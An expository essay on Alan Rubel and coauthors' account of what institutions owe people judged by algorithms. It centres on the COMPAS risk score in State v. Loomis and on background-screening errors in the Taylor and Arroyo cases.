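# Alan Rubel on the information owed to people judged by algorithms: COMPAS and State v. Loomis

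## Eric Loomis, his COMPAS score and the Wisconsin ruling

Alan Rubel, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, writes with Clinton Castro and Adam Pham about the ethics of automated decisions. They ask what institutions owe the people they judge with the help of a computer system, especially how much they must tell those people about the system. Their main example is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sent to prison in 2013 after seeing his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a person's risk of reoffending by a method its maker keeps secret.

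### The shooting, the plea and the sentence

Shortly after 2 a.m. on February 11, 2013, a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun twice into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) identify him as Michael Vang in the *Introduction* to their book *Algorithms and Autonomy*. Vang and Eric Loomis soon crashed the car into a snowbank and ran, and the police caught them both.

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five crimes, on the theory that he was driving when Vang fired. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said Vang came to his apartment afterwards and asked for a ride. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer on appeal, Michael Rosenberg (2015), supports this account with two witness statements, a test that excluded Loomis as a source of the DNA on the gun, and the absence of gunpowder residue on him.

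Loomis accepted conviction without a trial on two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The State dropped the other three (recklessly endangering safety and two firearms charges) but had them "read in". Under this Wisconsin practice, the prosecution permanently gives up a charge, but the judge may still consider the alleged conduct when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the remaining charges. For Loomis that maximum was seventeen and a half years. The judge, Scott Horne, warned him before he entered his plea that the shooting would count as a "serious, aggravating factor". Horne later found the State's version of the night more convincing than Loomis's.

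Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the state supreme court's opinion, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley 2016). She reports that Loomis received consecutive terms of four years for fleeing and seven for taking the car, with six of the eleven years in confinement and the rest under supervision. Other accounts, including Rubel, Castro and Pham's, give a total of sixteen and a half years. The larger figure probably includes the sentence in an older case about prescription pills, which Horne dealt with at the same hearing.

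### What COMPAS measures

Before sentencing, Horne ordered a presentence report, which gives a judge background on the defendant. Loomis's report had his COMPAS results attached. Northpointe, a company now part of Equivant, made COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions.

The assessment starts from the defendant's criminal file and an interview with him. The State's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), write in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* that the core version has 137 items. The software combines the answers into raw scores and ranks each one against the scores of a comparison population, called a norm group, divided into tenths. It reports the results as a bar chart with three bars, each running from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A bar at 8 means that the person's raw score fell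 in the eighth tenth of the norm group, counting up from the bottom. It does not mean an 80 percent chance of another crime, and the report contains no such percentage. All three of Loomis's bars were high. He did not object to a separate part of the report, which covers needs such as housing, work and drug treatment.

Northpointe publishes a good deal about the factors behind each COMPAS risk score. The general scale draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violence scale uses past violence, past failures to comply with supervision, problems at school or work, present age, and age at first arrest. The company treats the weight of each factor and the way the factors combine into a score as a trade secret. Even the corrections staff who fill in the assessment do not know these details. Rosenberg (2016), in *Reply Brief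 of Defendant-Appellant*, quotes their manual, which states that their training did not cover the weighting of questions and that they should consult a supervisor if a court wants testimony about it.

The secrecy affected the litigation, where the two sides disagreed about which factors determine the risk scores. Loomis's expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, who had extensive training in COMPAS, testified that the bars for general and violent risk depend only on age at first offense, current age and criminal history. Schimel and Remington replied that this was wrong and listed the factors from Northpointe's guide.

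He made a stronger point when he said that the judge could not tell whether Loomis had been compared with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. According to *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a later memo from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections to its staff, the state used Northpointe's norm groups until January 25, 2016. Those groups came from New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California, so Loomis's rank in 2013 compared him with people from six other states.

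Northpointe's own guide describes risk assessment as predicting group behavior, and says the scales can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Thompson compared this to car insurance. An insurer charges teenage boys with poor grades more because they crash more as a group, without knowing which of them will crash. The corrections department's guidance to staff gives the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense. The department expected staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten, and Northpointe encouraged them to override it when they did.

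Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Loomis's presentence report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. *COMPAS*, an undated set of slides from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, includes "In/Out Decision Tool" in a list of things COMPAS is not. Yet Horne said at a later hearing that judges "consistently get training" to use it in choosing between prison and supervision in the community. The State also found a 2009 article in which the tool's developers name sentencing decisions among its functions. Wisconsin judges were thus getting contradictory instructions about whether to use COMPAS for the decision Horne had to make.

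### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually grade a tool like COMPAS by its AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One study the court cited, the New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, found an AUC of 0.71 among people on probation. A footnote to one of the concurring opinions in Loomis's case wrongly describes this as "71% accuracy". An AUC of 0.71 means that the tool scored the reoffender higher in about 71% of such pairs, not that it was right about 71% of people.

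Other evidence before the court was mixed. Schimel and Remington reported a range of 0.66 to 0.73 from a primer for judges, and called it moderate. Bradley, citing the same primer, puts the bottom of the range at 0.50. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, or that different assessors would rate the same person alike. In California's own validation study three years later, the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence scale fell short of it. A 2014 study cited in the same concurrence found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS, and if that is right, the secret part of the formula adds little.

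Two months before the ruling, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed this, arguing that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims can be true. If one group has a higher overall rate of rearrest, an imperfect score that indicates the same risk for everyone will wrongly flag a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders. Loomis is white, so the finding gave him no personal grounds for complaint, but it was relevant to whether courts should use the tool at all. Bradley described the dispute but declined to settle it, writing that the court was not in a position to judge the science.

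Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population when Horne used it. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections completed a norming study in 2015, and in January 2016 it replaced the six-state comparison groups with Wisconsin ones, the main one containing 76,776 assessments. Norming, which is sometimes mistaken for validation, changes only the group a person is ranked against. Validation requires following people after release to see whether those with high scores reoffend more. In 2024, Loudermilk Bhatia's undergraduate thesis at the University of Chicago, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, still called for rigorous external validation. Using data from the department, the thesis found that the scores track reoffending at a general level, though sentence lengths may not follow the scores. This evidence is limited, and it doesn't show how well the tool predicted reoffending in 2013,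 with the old norm groups.

### Three arguments from due process

Loomis asked Horne for a new sentencing hearing, lost, and appealed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him on July 13, 2016, without a dissent. He had argued that using a COMPAS risk score at sentencing violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

His main argument concerned secrecy. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977) the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on pages of a presentence report that the defense never saw. The defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain" them. In *State v. Skaff* (1989) the Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied the principle to lesser penalties. Skaff's lawyer had read the report, but the judge would not let Skaff read it, and the appeals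 court reasoned that nobody is better placed than the defendant to spot its errors. Rosenberg argued that COMPAS put Loomis in the same position, as if a defendant could read the sentence a report recommended but not the findings behind it.

Bradley thought the analogy was imperfect because Loomis had seen his scores. The report attached to his file also listed 21 questions with the answers given for him, such as twelve prior arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. The judge had the same copy of the report and no more information than Loomis did.

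This answers *Gardner* as a case about one side withholding documents, but it is a weaker answer to the reason behind *Gardner*, which was to give the defendant a chance to respond. A defendant who can check the inputs and read the output still cannot say that the tool gave too much weight to his age at first arrest, or that one wrong answer moved him from a 6 to an 8. The State had two replies. The first was that nobody needs the formula to test the tool, because researchers can follow people and count who reoffends. That is correct, and Rosenberg conceded in his reply brief that the case was not about the validity of COMPAS. But a validation study shows how a tool performs over thousands of people, not how it arrived at a particular defendant's score. The second reply was that courts already accept psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness, though no one can know how a psychiatrist weighs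 each factor. But a psychiatrist can be questioned on the witness stand. Rosenberg pointed to Wisconsin commitment cases in which courts had allowed actuarial risk scores. The defense in those cases had cross-examined the experts who used the scores, whereas the only expert who testified in Loomis's case was his own.

Loomis also argued that a score built on group data denied him an individualized sentence. Bradley agreed that this would be a serious problem if the score determined the sentence. But she held that a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more complete information and so helps fit the sentence to the person.

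The last argument was about gender, which Wisconsin judges may not use as a ground for a sentence. The two sides disagreed about what the software did. Loomis's side said that it treated being male as a risk factor, which would raise his score. The State said that it only compared men with men, which would lower his score. Schimel and Remington gave the example of a six-foot man, who looks a little tall among men and much taller in a mixed crowd. The corrections department's 2016 memo, which provides for separate male and female norm groups, fits the State's description. Bradley did not need to decide which side was right. She held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that, in any case, Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his gender.

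### The limits the court set

The court allowed COMPAS at sentencing on conditions. A judge may not use the risk score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether the state can safely supervise him in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment has to state these limits, along with five cautions:

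- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, no one has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs constant monitoring and re-norming.
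- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The reference to a national sample was already out of date for new assessments, because the state had changed its norm groups six months earlier. The limits themselves are a larger problem. Bradley lets a judge use the score as one factor in assessing whether a person can live safely under supervision, but not in deciding whether to imprison him, and these are nearly the same question when the choice is between probation and prison.

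At the sentencing in August 2013, Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He said he was ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". In January 2015, at a hearing on Loomis's motion, Horne said that "the sentence would have been exactly the same" if no one had attached COMPAS to the presentence report, because he had used it to corroborate what the other factors already showed.

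Bradley accepted this and concluded that Horne had given the score "little or no weight". Her reading has some support, since the transcript contains other weighty reasons for the sentence, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have contested the same sentence had Horne never mentioned COMPAS. Still, a judge's account of what he would have done, offered seventeen months later in defense of his own decision, is weak evidence. The same court had held in *State v. Travis* (2013) that a judge's after-the-fact denial of reliance does not settle the matter. Rosenberg quoted that passage, and Bradley does not answer it in her opinion. Rubel, Castro and Pham grant that the score may have made no difference to the sentence, but argue that Loomis was wronged anyway.

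### Two concurrences and what followed

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but was concerned that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but that relying on it would violate due process. Her distinction fits the record poorly. The State had argued before Horne that he did not rely on the score, but it dropped that argument on appeal, and Schimel and Remington told the supreme court outright that he did rely on it. They may have meant only that the score was one of his reasons. If they meant "rely" in Roggensack's sense, her rule would have required a different outcome.

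Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges who use such a tool to set out its strengths and weaknesses on the record. Her own court wrote rules for using COMPAS without understanding it. She recalled that at oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works, and "few answers were available". Northpointe, the one party that did understand the tool, had asked to file a brief on its history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson dissented from that refusal and wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get".

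The company behind COMPAS, equivant, welcomed the ruling in a short notice to customers, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*. The notice has the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing" and quotes the words "if used properly", but it doesn't set out the court's three limits. In *Evidence-Based Practices and COMPAS*, a fact sheet written after critical news reports, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections had already told its staff that the tool should not be the sole or deciding factor at sentencing and that the department expected no change in how it used COMPAS. The state still uses the tool. In a report for fiscal year 2025, the department says it uses COMPAS from intake onwards to assess risk and needs, and that the assessments affect which programs people enter and how the state supervises them.

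Loomis took his case to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear it on June 26, 2017. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, and it left the Wisconsin decision in force.

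## Four ways a scoring system can fail to respect a person

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, begin with a puzzle about Loomis. The court seems to have wronged him, but most criticism of automated decisions concerns harm or discrimination, and neither clearly applies to him. He might have received the same sentence without COMPAS. He is white, so the racial disparity that ProPublica reported did not work against him.

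Rubel and his coauthors think the obvious objection to COMPAS, that it is secret, is incomplete without an explanation of why secrecy matters. Their explanation is based on respect for autonomy. They describe three ways a scoring system can fail to respect the people it scores, and a fourth wrong that concerns the people who use the system. Their argument is moral, so a practice can fail by their standards and still be lawful.

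### Autonomy and wrongs without harm

Rubel and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to govern oneself. An autonomous person develops her own sense of what matters and makes the important decisions of her life by it. The idea draws heavily on Immanuel Kant, who held that a person acts autonomously when she follows principles that she sets for herself and that could hold for everyone. Unlike Kant, Rubel and colleagues stress that people form their values within a society, which affects both the values they come across and their chances of living by them. They also hold that autonomy supports a moral claim only where exercising it is compatible with other people's reasonable interests.

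Deception can be a wrongful failure of respect even when it does no harm. A lie may spare someone's feelings and do him no harm, but the liar has still bypassed his ability to decide for his own reasons. Paternalism is similar. Someone who overrides your choice for your own good may leave you better off, but does so out of distrust in your judgment. If such acts can wrong a person who loses nothing by them, so can a sentencing procedure that leaves the sentence unchanged. The authors accept that such wrongs could be called "harms" in a very broad sense, but argue that they do not reduce to material loss, injury or discrimination.

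### Judging people by a system they could not reasonably endorse

The first wrong is judging people by a system they could not reasonably accept. In the chapter *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) turn this idea into the reasonable endorsement test, which permits an action only if principles that "each person subject to it could reasonably endorse" would allow it. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation. A system is therefore not wrong merely because some people lose out under it. For example, an ineffective teacher can reasonably endorse a rule under which schools dismiss ineffective teachers.

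Rubel and colleagues use the case of IMPACT, a scoring system for teachers in Washington, DC, to work out what makes a system acceptable. The city's schools fired roughly the bottom 2 percent of teachers by IMPACT score in 2010 and the bottom 5 percent in 2011. A large part of the score was a "value-added" measure, which tries to isolate one teacher's contribution to students' results on annual tests. The system had a real advantage, since teachers could do little to raise their scores by ingratiating themselves with administrators. But Rubel and colleagues find three faults in it.

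*Reliability.* Teachers can accept dismissal for bad teaching, but IMPACT was not good at detecting bad teaching. The American Statistical Association warned that teachers account for about 1 to 14 percent of the variability in test scores, and that rankings based on value-added measures are unstable. Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example, but her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average.

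*Responsibility.* Suppose a system measures learning perfectly, and two teachers score badly. One gave her class unsuitable work, and the other taught in a classroom without air-conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score. Poverty was a similar obstacle for teachers in Washington, where 88 percent of students in the city's poorest ward came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest. The 2021 chapter extends the condition to things teachers could do but shouldn't be required to do, such as repairing the air-conditioner themselves.

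*Stakes.* Teachers might have accepted an unreliable measure as feedback if the schools had only shown each teacher her score in private, but they could not accept it as a reason to end their careers.

The authors argue that COMPAS does badly on the same conditions. They call it moderately reliable, citing researchers associated with Northpointe who put its accuracy at about 68 percent. (If that figure is an AUC, it is not the share of defendants COMPAS classifies correctly.) The stakes were as high as Wisconsin law allows, since prison is the state's harshest punishment. The same tool would be much easier to endorse if it were used to match offenders with drug treatment or housing.

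Their argument about responsibility is weakened by examples that may not affect the risk scores. They point out that the COMPAS questionnaire asks about things no defendant is responsible for: how old he was when his parents separated, whether a parent or sibling was ever arrested, and whether friends or family have been victims of crime. But COMPAS also assesses needs, and some questions may serve only that purpose. Northpointe does not list family background among the main factors in its general and violent risk scales. Present age would have been a safer example, because it does count toward the violence scale. The uncertainty results from the secrecy, since nobody outside the company can check what affects the scores.

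Rubel and his coauthors say that a system becomes harder to endorse as it adds factors the defendant is not responsible for, but they don't hold that a sentence must exclude all such factors. This leaves open how many are too many, which depends partly on the alternative. The test draws on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which a person who objects to a principle has to weigh his own burden against the burdens that other arrangements would put on other people. A defendant who rejects COMPAS gets a judge's own estimate of his risk, which might be less accurate and might rest on the same facts about his age and employment. Rubel and his coauthors do not make this comparison when they apply the test to Loomis.

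### Relative burden

The 2021 chapter adds a fourth condition, relative burden. An uneven burden counts against a system if the burden is arbitrary, reflects some other distinction that nobody can justify, or adds to a group's existing disadvantage. Rubel and colleagues illustrate the last case with an imaginary tool, SIMPLE COMPAS, which sorts 450 defendants into high and low risk.

| | Black defendants (300) | White defendants (150) |
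|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 50 |
| High risk, but do not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Low risk | 100 | 100 |
| Low risk, but reoffend | 20 | 20 |

For everyone, a high rating means an 80 percent chance of reoffending and a low rating means a 20 percent chance. This is the kind of fairness Northpointe claimed for COMPAS. Yet the tool wrongly labels about 13 percent of black defendants as high risk and under 7 percent of white defendants. The gap is wider when counting only people who do not reoffend, as ProPublica did. In that group, a third of black defendants get the wrong label, compared with a ninth of white defendants.

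The authors then suppose that black and white citizens in this imaginary place use drugs at similar rates, but that the police stop and search black citizens more often. They compare SIMPLE COMPAS with a second tool, EVEN COMPAS, which mislabels all defendants at the same rate that SIMPLE COMPAS mislabels black defendants. EVEN COMPAS is worse for white defendants and no better for black ones, but it seems less objectionable. They conclude that the uneven burden is a wrong separate from reliability, responsibility and stakes.

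However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the police also no longer discriminate in the second example. A reader who objects only to the first example may be reacting to the police discrimination. Rubel and his co-authors could answer that this is what they mean by a burden that adds to an existing one. Even so, the example does not show that uneven error rates are wrong when they don't stem from a prior injustice.

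Loomis himself has no complaint under this condition. The authors think the court was right to reject his argument about gender, because a tool that ignored gender could overstate the risk that women pose. But the test requires that everyone subject to a system could endorse it, so COMPAS can fail because of what it does to black defendants. That would make its use on Loomis impermissible without explaining how it wronged him, which was the original puzzle. That explanation has to come from the other conditions and the other wrongs.

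### Withholding information and "herding"

The second wrong is denying people information about a system that judges them. People need information to act on their values and to understand what is happening to them, and Rubel and colleagues argue that an institution fails to respect them if it withholds that information without good reason. Loomis would therefore have a claim to know how COMPAS produced his score even if knowing could not have helped him in court.

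The third wrong, which the authors call "herding", is lumping individuals' interests together when each person's should count separately. They take the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who objected that utilitarianism ignores "the distinction between persons". A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare as if it belonged to one person, so a gain for someone else can cancel out a loss to you.

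The first example is Uber. Its software chooses routes that balance two of the company's aims, learning about a city and using that knowledge to route cars efficiently, and these aims differ from the drivers' and passengers' own interests. Rubel and his coauthors concede that Uber may be doing nothing wrong here, because it is not holding any driver responsible for what the drivers did collectively. Tennessee came closer to doing that with its teachers. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, subjects that the state's tests did not cover, so the state rated them partly on the average results of their whole schools. In 2013–14 those averages fell from the best possible score to the worst. Both women's classroom observations remained excellent, but Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner lost her chance to be considered for tenure. A federal court upheld the system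 because it had a conceivable rational connection to a legitimate goal, a standard that is very easy to meet.

Loomis made a similar complaint when he argued that the judge had sentenced him as a member of a high-risk group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recognized a legal right to an individualized sentence, which Rubel and his coauthors trace to a moral duty to treat people as distinct.

The parallel with the teachers is imperfect. Tennessee rated Braeuner on the test results of students in subjects she did not teach. COMPAS scored Loomis on facts about himself, and used data about other people to estimate what those facts predict. Any prediction about a person relies on experience of other people, including a judge's hunch that a man with twelve arrests will be arrested again. Statistical inference is also not quite what worried Rawls, who objected to trading one person's interests against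 another's. The complaint is stronger if it concerns how the prediction is used. Punishing a man more harshly because people like him reoffend makes him answer for what others did, whereas offering him drug treatment on the same evidence does not.

### Agency laundering

The fourth wrong concerns how decision-makers present their own part in a decision. The authors call it agency laundering, after money laundering, in which a criminal hides illegal cash by mixing it with honest income. Their example is a business owner who wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend doing so, and when the employees protest, she points to the consultant's report. She may have been entitled to lay them off, but she was wrong to hide that the decision was hers.

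In the 2020 paper, someone launders her agency when four conditions hold:

1. She has authority over an action, both officially and in practice.
2. She gives some other process, person or body practical authority over it.
3. She attributes morally relevant qualities to its conclusions, such as neutrality or reliability, whether openly or by implication.
4. In doing so, she obscures her own authority over the action.

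Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, recast these conditions in terms of responsibility and add a fifth, that the agent consequently fails to account adequately for something she is responsible for. This condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A department chair launders his agency if he packs a committee to abolish a subject he dislikes, but not if he passes the question to a committee because he believes in shared governance, even if he can foresee the answer.

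A trial judge who uses COMPAS could easily meet the first three conditions. He has authority over the sentence, he lets the score influence it, and by using the score he implies that it is accurate and fair. Rubel and his coauthors nevertheless conclude that Loomis's case was not laundering. Judge Horne gave reasons besides the score, and the supreme court then required every judge who uses COMPAS to do the same. A Wisconsin judge therefore can't answer a defendant's demand for reasons by citing the score alone.

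This is a fair reading of what the court was trying to do, but it relies on judges' stated reasons being their real ones. Rubel and colleagues raise the possibility that Horne was "confabulating", attaching his own reasons to a conclusion he had taken from COMPAS. In that case, they say, his explanation would obscure the tool's influence rather than his own. They don't treat this as laundering, but it would hardly be better for Loomis, who would still have received an inaccurate account of why he went to prison. Requiring judges to list other factors can't prevent this, because a sentencing judge can nearly always find some.

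### Are human judges any more transparent?

Judges can misreport their own reasons, and committees and bureaucracies can also be opaque, treat people as members of a group, and give officials something to hide behind. Rubel and colleagues accept this, and take it as a sign that the underlying moral concerns go deeper than algorithms. But they add that algorithms make the problems worse. People trust mathematical models too much and hesitate to criticize what they find hard to understand. They understand intuitively how humans go wrong, for instance through groupthink or motivated reasoning, but lack the same grasp of how algorithms do. The law also protects many algorithms as intellectual property.

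The appeal to intuition is the weakest of these replies. Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, who think people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they already understand human decisions.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, take the objection furthest. They argue that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. A judge's stated reasons may be rationalizations, and even the judge cannot observe the mental process that produced the decision. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's discretionary decisions or assessment of a witness. Since society accepts such reasons from people, Zerilli and colleagues think it should accept comparable explanations from machines without insisting on access to their inner workings. In their view, the transparency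 owed should depend on a decision's stakes, whether a person or a machine makes it.

Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human and machine opacity differ. Human minds are opaque but familiar, because they evolved slowly, work in much the same way in everyone, and go wrong in predictable ways. Opaque AI systems vary widely, change fast, and could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. This argument is persuasive for the systems Hill has in mind, but less so for COMPAS, which applies one formula to everyone, while two judges may sentence the same man very differently. Other defenders of a stricter standard for machines argue that people bear more responsibility for how an algorithm works than for how a brain works, because they can inspect and redesign the algorithm.

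That second argument fits COMPAS well. The debate over double standards is mostly about deep learning, where even the engineers cannot say in ordinary terms why a system gave a particular answer. Northpointe, however, knows how COMPAS weighs each factor and chooses not to disclose it. Zerilli and colleagues favor some form of right to an explanation, and they suggest that people most want to know how a system weighed the factors in their case. Loomis could not find out even that, so he could accept their single standard and still complain.

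According to the later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao thinks that in sentencing we should compare computers with judges' existing practice, not with an ideal that no court has achieved. In *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), he considers an algorithm that would predict what sentence a judge in a given jurisdiction would find proportionate, as a remedy for arbitrariness and bias. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* accepts that a modest improvement on the status quo can be worth having, but objects that nobody can recognize an improvement without some idea of the goal.

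In Loomis's case, the existing practice was for a judge to sentence without a score. COMPAS left the decision to Judge Horne, whose own reasoning was as opaque as any judge's, and added a secret formula. By Chiao's comparison, this would be an improvement only if the score made the judge's decision more accurate or less arbitrary, and no one had tested that in Wisconsin when Horne used it.

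## When information is owed, and why

People judged by an algorithm may have no idea how it reached its result, even when the system is accurate and its penalties are mild. In "What We Informationally Owe Each Other", a chapter in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue that respect for people's autonomy includes letting them have certain information about the systems that judge them, and some power to correct that information. This is a real moral claim, but a "defeasible" one, meaning that weightier considerations can override it. It does not extend to everything that might help a person understand her life.

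### Catherine Taylor and Carmen Arroyo

The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job. Her background report listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine, though she had no criminal history. ChoicePoint, which produced the report, had confused her with a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. The company had an address, a Social Security number and a credit report that it could have used to distinguish the two women, but its "instant" product searched bulk data without checking them. The company said it could not alter its sources, so the next employer to order an instant report would see the same charge.

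Taylor then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports on her. One of them, Tenant Tracker, screened her for federal housing assistance and added the charges against a Chantel Taylor of Florida. PublicData.com, which also spread false information about her, had a written policy of not changing its records when someone reported a mistake.

Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail had an accident in 2015 that left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. In April 2016 she asked WinnResidential, the company managing her building in Connecticut, to let him move with her into a larger apartment. WinnResidential screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records and flags those that meet the landlord's criteria. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager, who could not see what the record was, told Arroyo that her son could not move in.

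According to the Second Circuit's decision in Arroyo's lawsuit, *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), CoreLogic's CrimSAFE gives every new user the full record by default. WinnResidential had switched this off for on-site staff, fearing that leasing commissions would influence their decisions, but its senior managers kept access. This contradicts Rubel and colleagues, who blame CoreLogic for the missing details and say it gave them to neither the landlord nor the family. The record was a Pennsylvania shoplifting charge that was still pending when WinnResidential refused him, although Rubel and colleagues describe the charges as old and withdrawn.

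Mikhail had a legal right to see his file. His mother, who was his court-appointed conservator, asked CoreLogic for it. The company first told her to send a power of attorney, which he lacked the capacity to grant. In November 2016 it agreed to accept her conservatorship certificate if the copy showed the court's seal, but the copy she sent didn't show it. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut rejected the housing discrimination claims but awarded Mikhail $4,000 in damages over the file.

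In February 2026 the Second Circuit reversed that award and affirmed that CoreLogic was not liable to Arroyo for housing discrimination. It vacated the ruling on a parallel claim by the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group that sued with her, because the group lacked standing. On Arroyo's main discrimination claim, the court held that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, because the landlord chose the criteria and made the decision. It also held that Arroyo could not blame CoreLogic for withholding the file, because she had never sent valid proof of her authority.

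The ruling concerns liability under two statutes and does not settle what anyone morally owed Arroyo, but it does affect who owed it. Rubel and colleagues describe a claim to information about a system but don't specify who has to supply it. WinnResidential's management could see the details all along, but Arroyo learned of the charge from the company only in December 2016, about eight months after the refusal.

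### Acting and understanding

Rubel and colleagues think that Taylor and Arroyo could both object under the reasonable endorsement test, but that the test mainly covers their material losses. Both women suffered a separate wrong in not knowing why they had lost a job or a home.

People need such information both to act and to understand, and the authors link each purpose to a kind of agency. *Practical agency* is the ability to act effectively on one's values. Someone who cares about her career has to know how her organization works and what her job requires, and a supervisor who withholds that information makes it harder for her to pursue it. *Cognitive agency* is the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to believe and feel about it. The authors base this on the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's work, which distinguishes deciding whether to do something from deciding whether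 to believe it. People have some control, which Hieronymi calls evaluative control, over how they respond to their circumstances, such as whether they resent a decision or accept it as fair.

Rubel and colleagues draw on Thomas Hill Jr.'s essay "Autonomy and Benevolent Lies" to show that cognitive agency supports a claim of its own. Hill argues that a kind lie is an affront to a person's autonomy even if it changes nothing he does, because it prevents him from understanding his own situation. If so, people have a claim to understand their lives whether or not they can use that understanding. Rubel and colleagues extend the argument from lying to withholding information, citing Rubel's earlier work on privacy and the USA Patriot Act. They argue that a person who lacks the facts about an important part of her life can misunderstand it as badly as someone who believes a lie.

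The extension is weaker than the original argument. A liar tries to create a false belief by exploiting the other person's trust, while someone who stays silent may do neither. The victim of a lie usually doesn't know there is anything to find out, whereas Arroyo knew she was missing the reason. Silence also wrongs someone only if the silent party ought to have spoken, as Rubel and colleagues accept. A person trying to eat better needs recipes, but nobody thwarts her agency by failing to supply them. Their extension is more convincing when an institution has already made a serious decision about someone, presents it as a response to her conduct, and keeps the reasons to itself, leaving her to guess what it thinks she did.

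### Information a person can act on

The authors' Principle of Informed Practical Agency gives a person a defeasible claim to information about a decision system affecting her life when four conditions hold:

- (a) The information advances her practical agency.
- (b) It does so because the system has restricted her practical agency.
- (c) The system's effects bear heavily on significant parts of her life.
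- (d) The information allows her to correct or mitigate those effects.

Under a strong version of the principle, the claim has more weight if (e) the system is presented as relying on factors for which she is responsible and (f) it makes errors, even if these are too rare to make the whole system unacceptable.

Taylor meets all six conditions. She lost a job because of reports that were supposed to describe her own crimes but were wrong. Once she knows that the software confuses people with similar names and that the companies use one another's databases, she can warn an employer or insist on a more careful search.

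For many people, condition (d) will be the hardest to meet. Rubel and colleagues note that employers and landlords rarely reverse a decision after someone shows that the background report was faulty, so Taylor's practical claim mostly concerns her next application. Condition (a) adds little, because information that lets her reduce the effects of a system that has restricted her already advances her practical agency.

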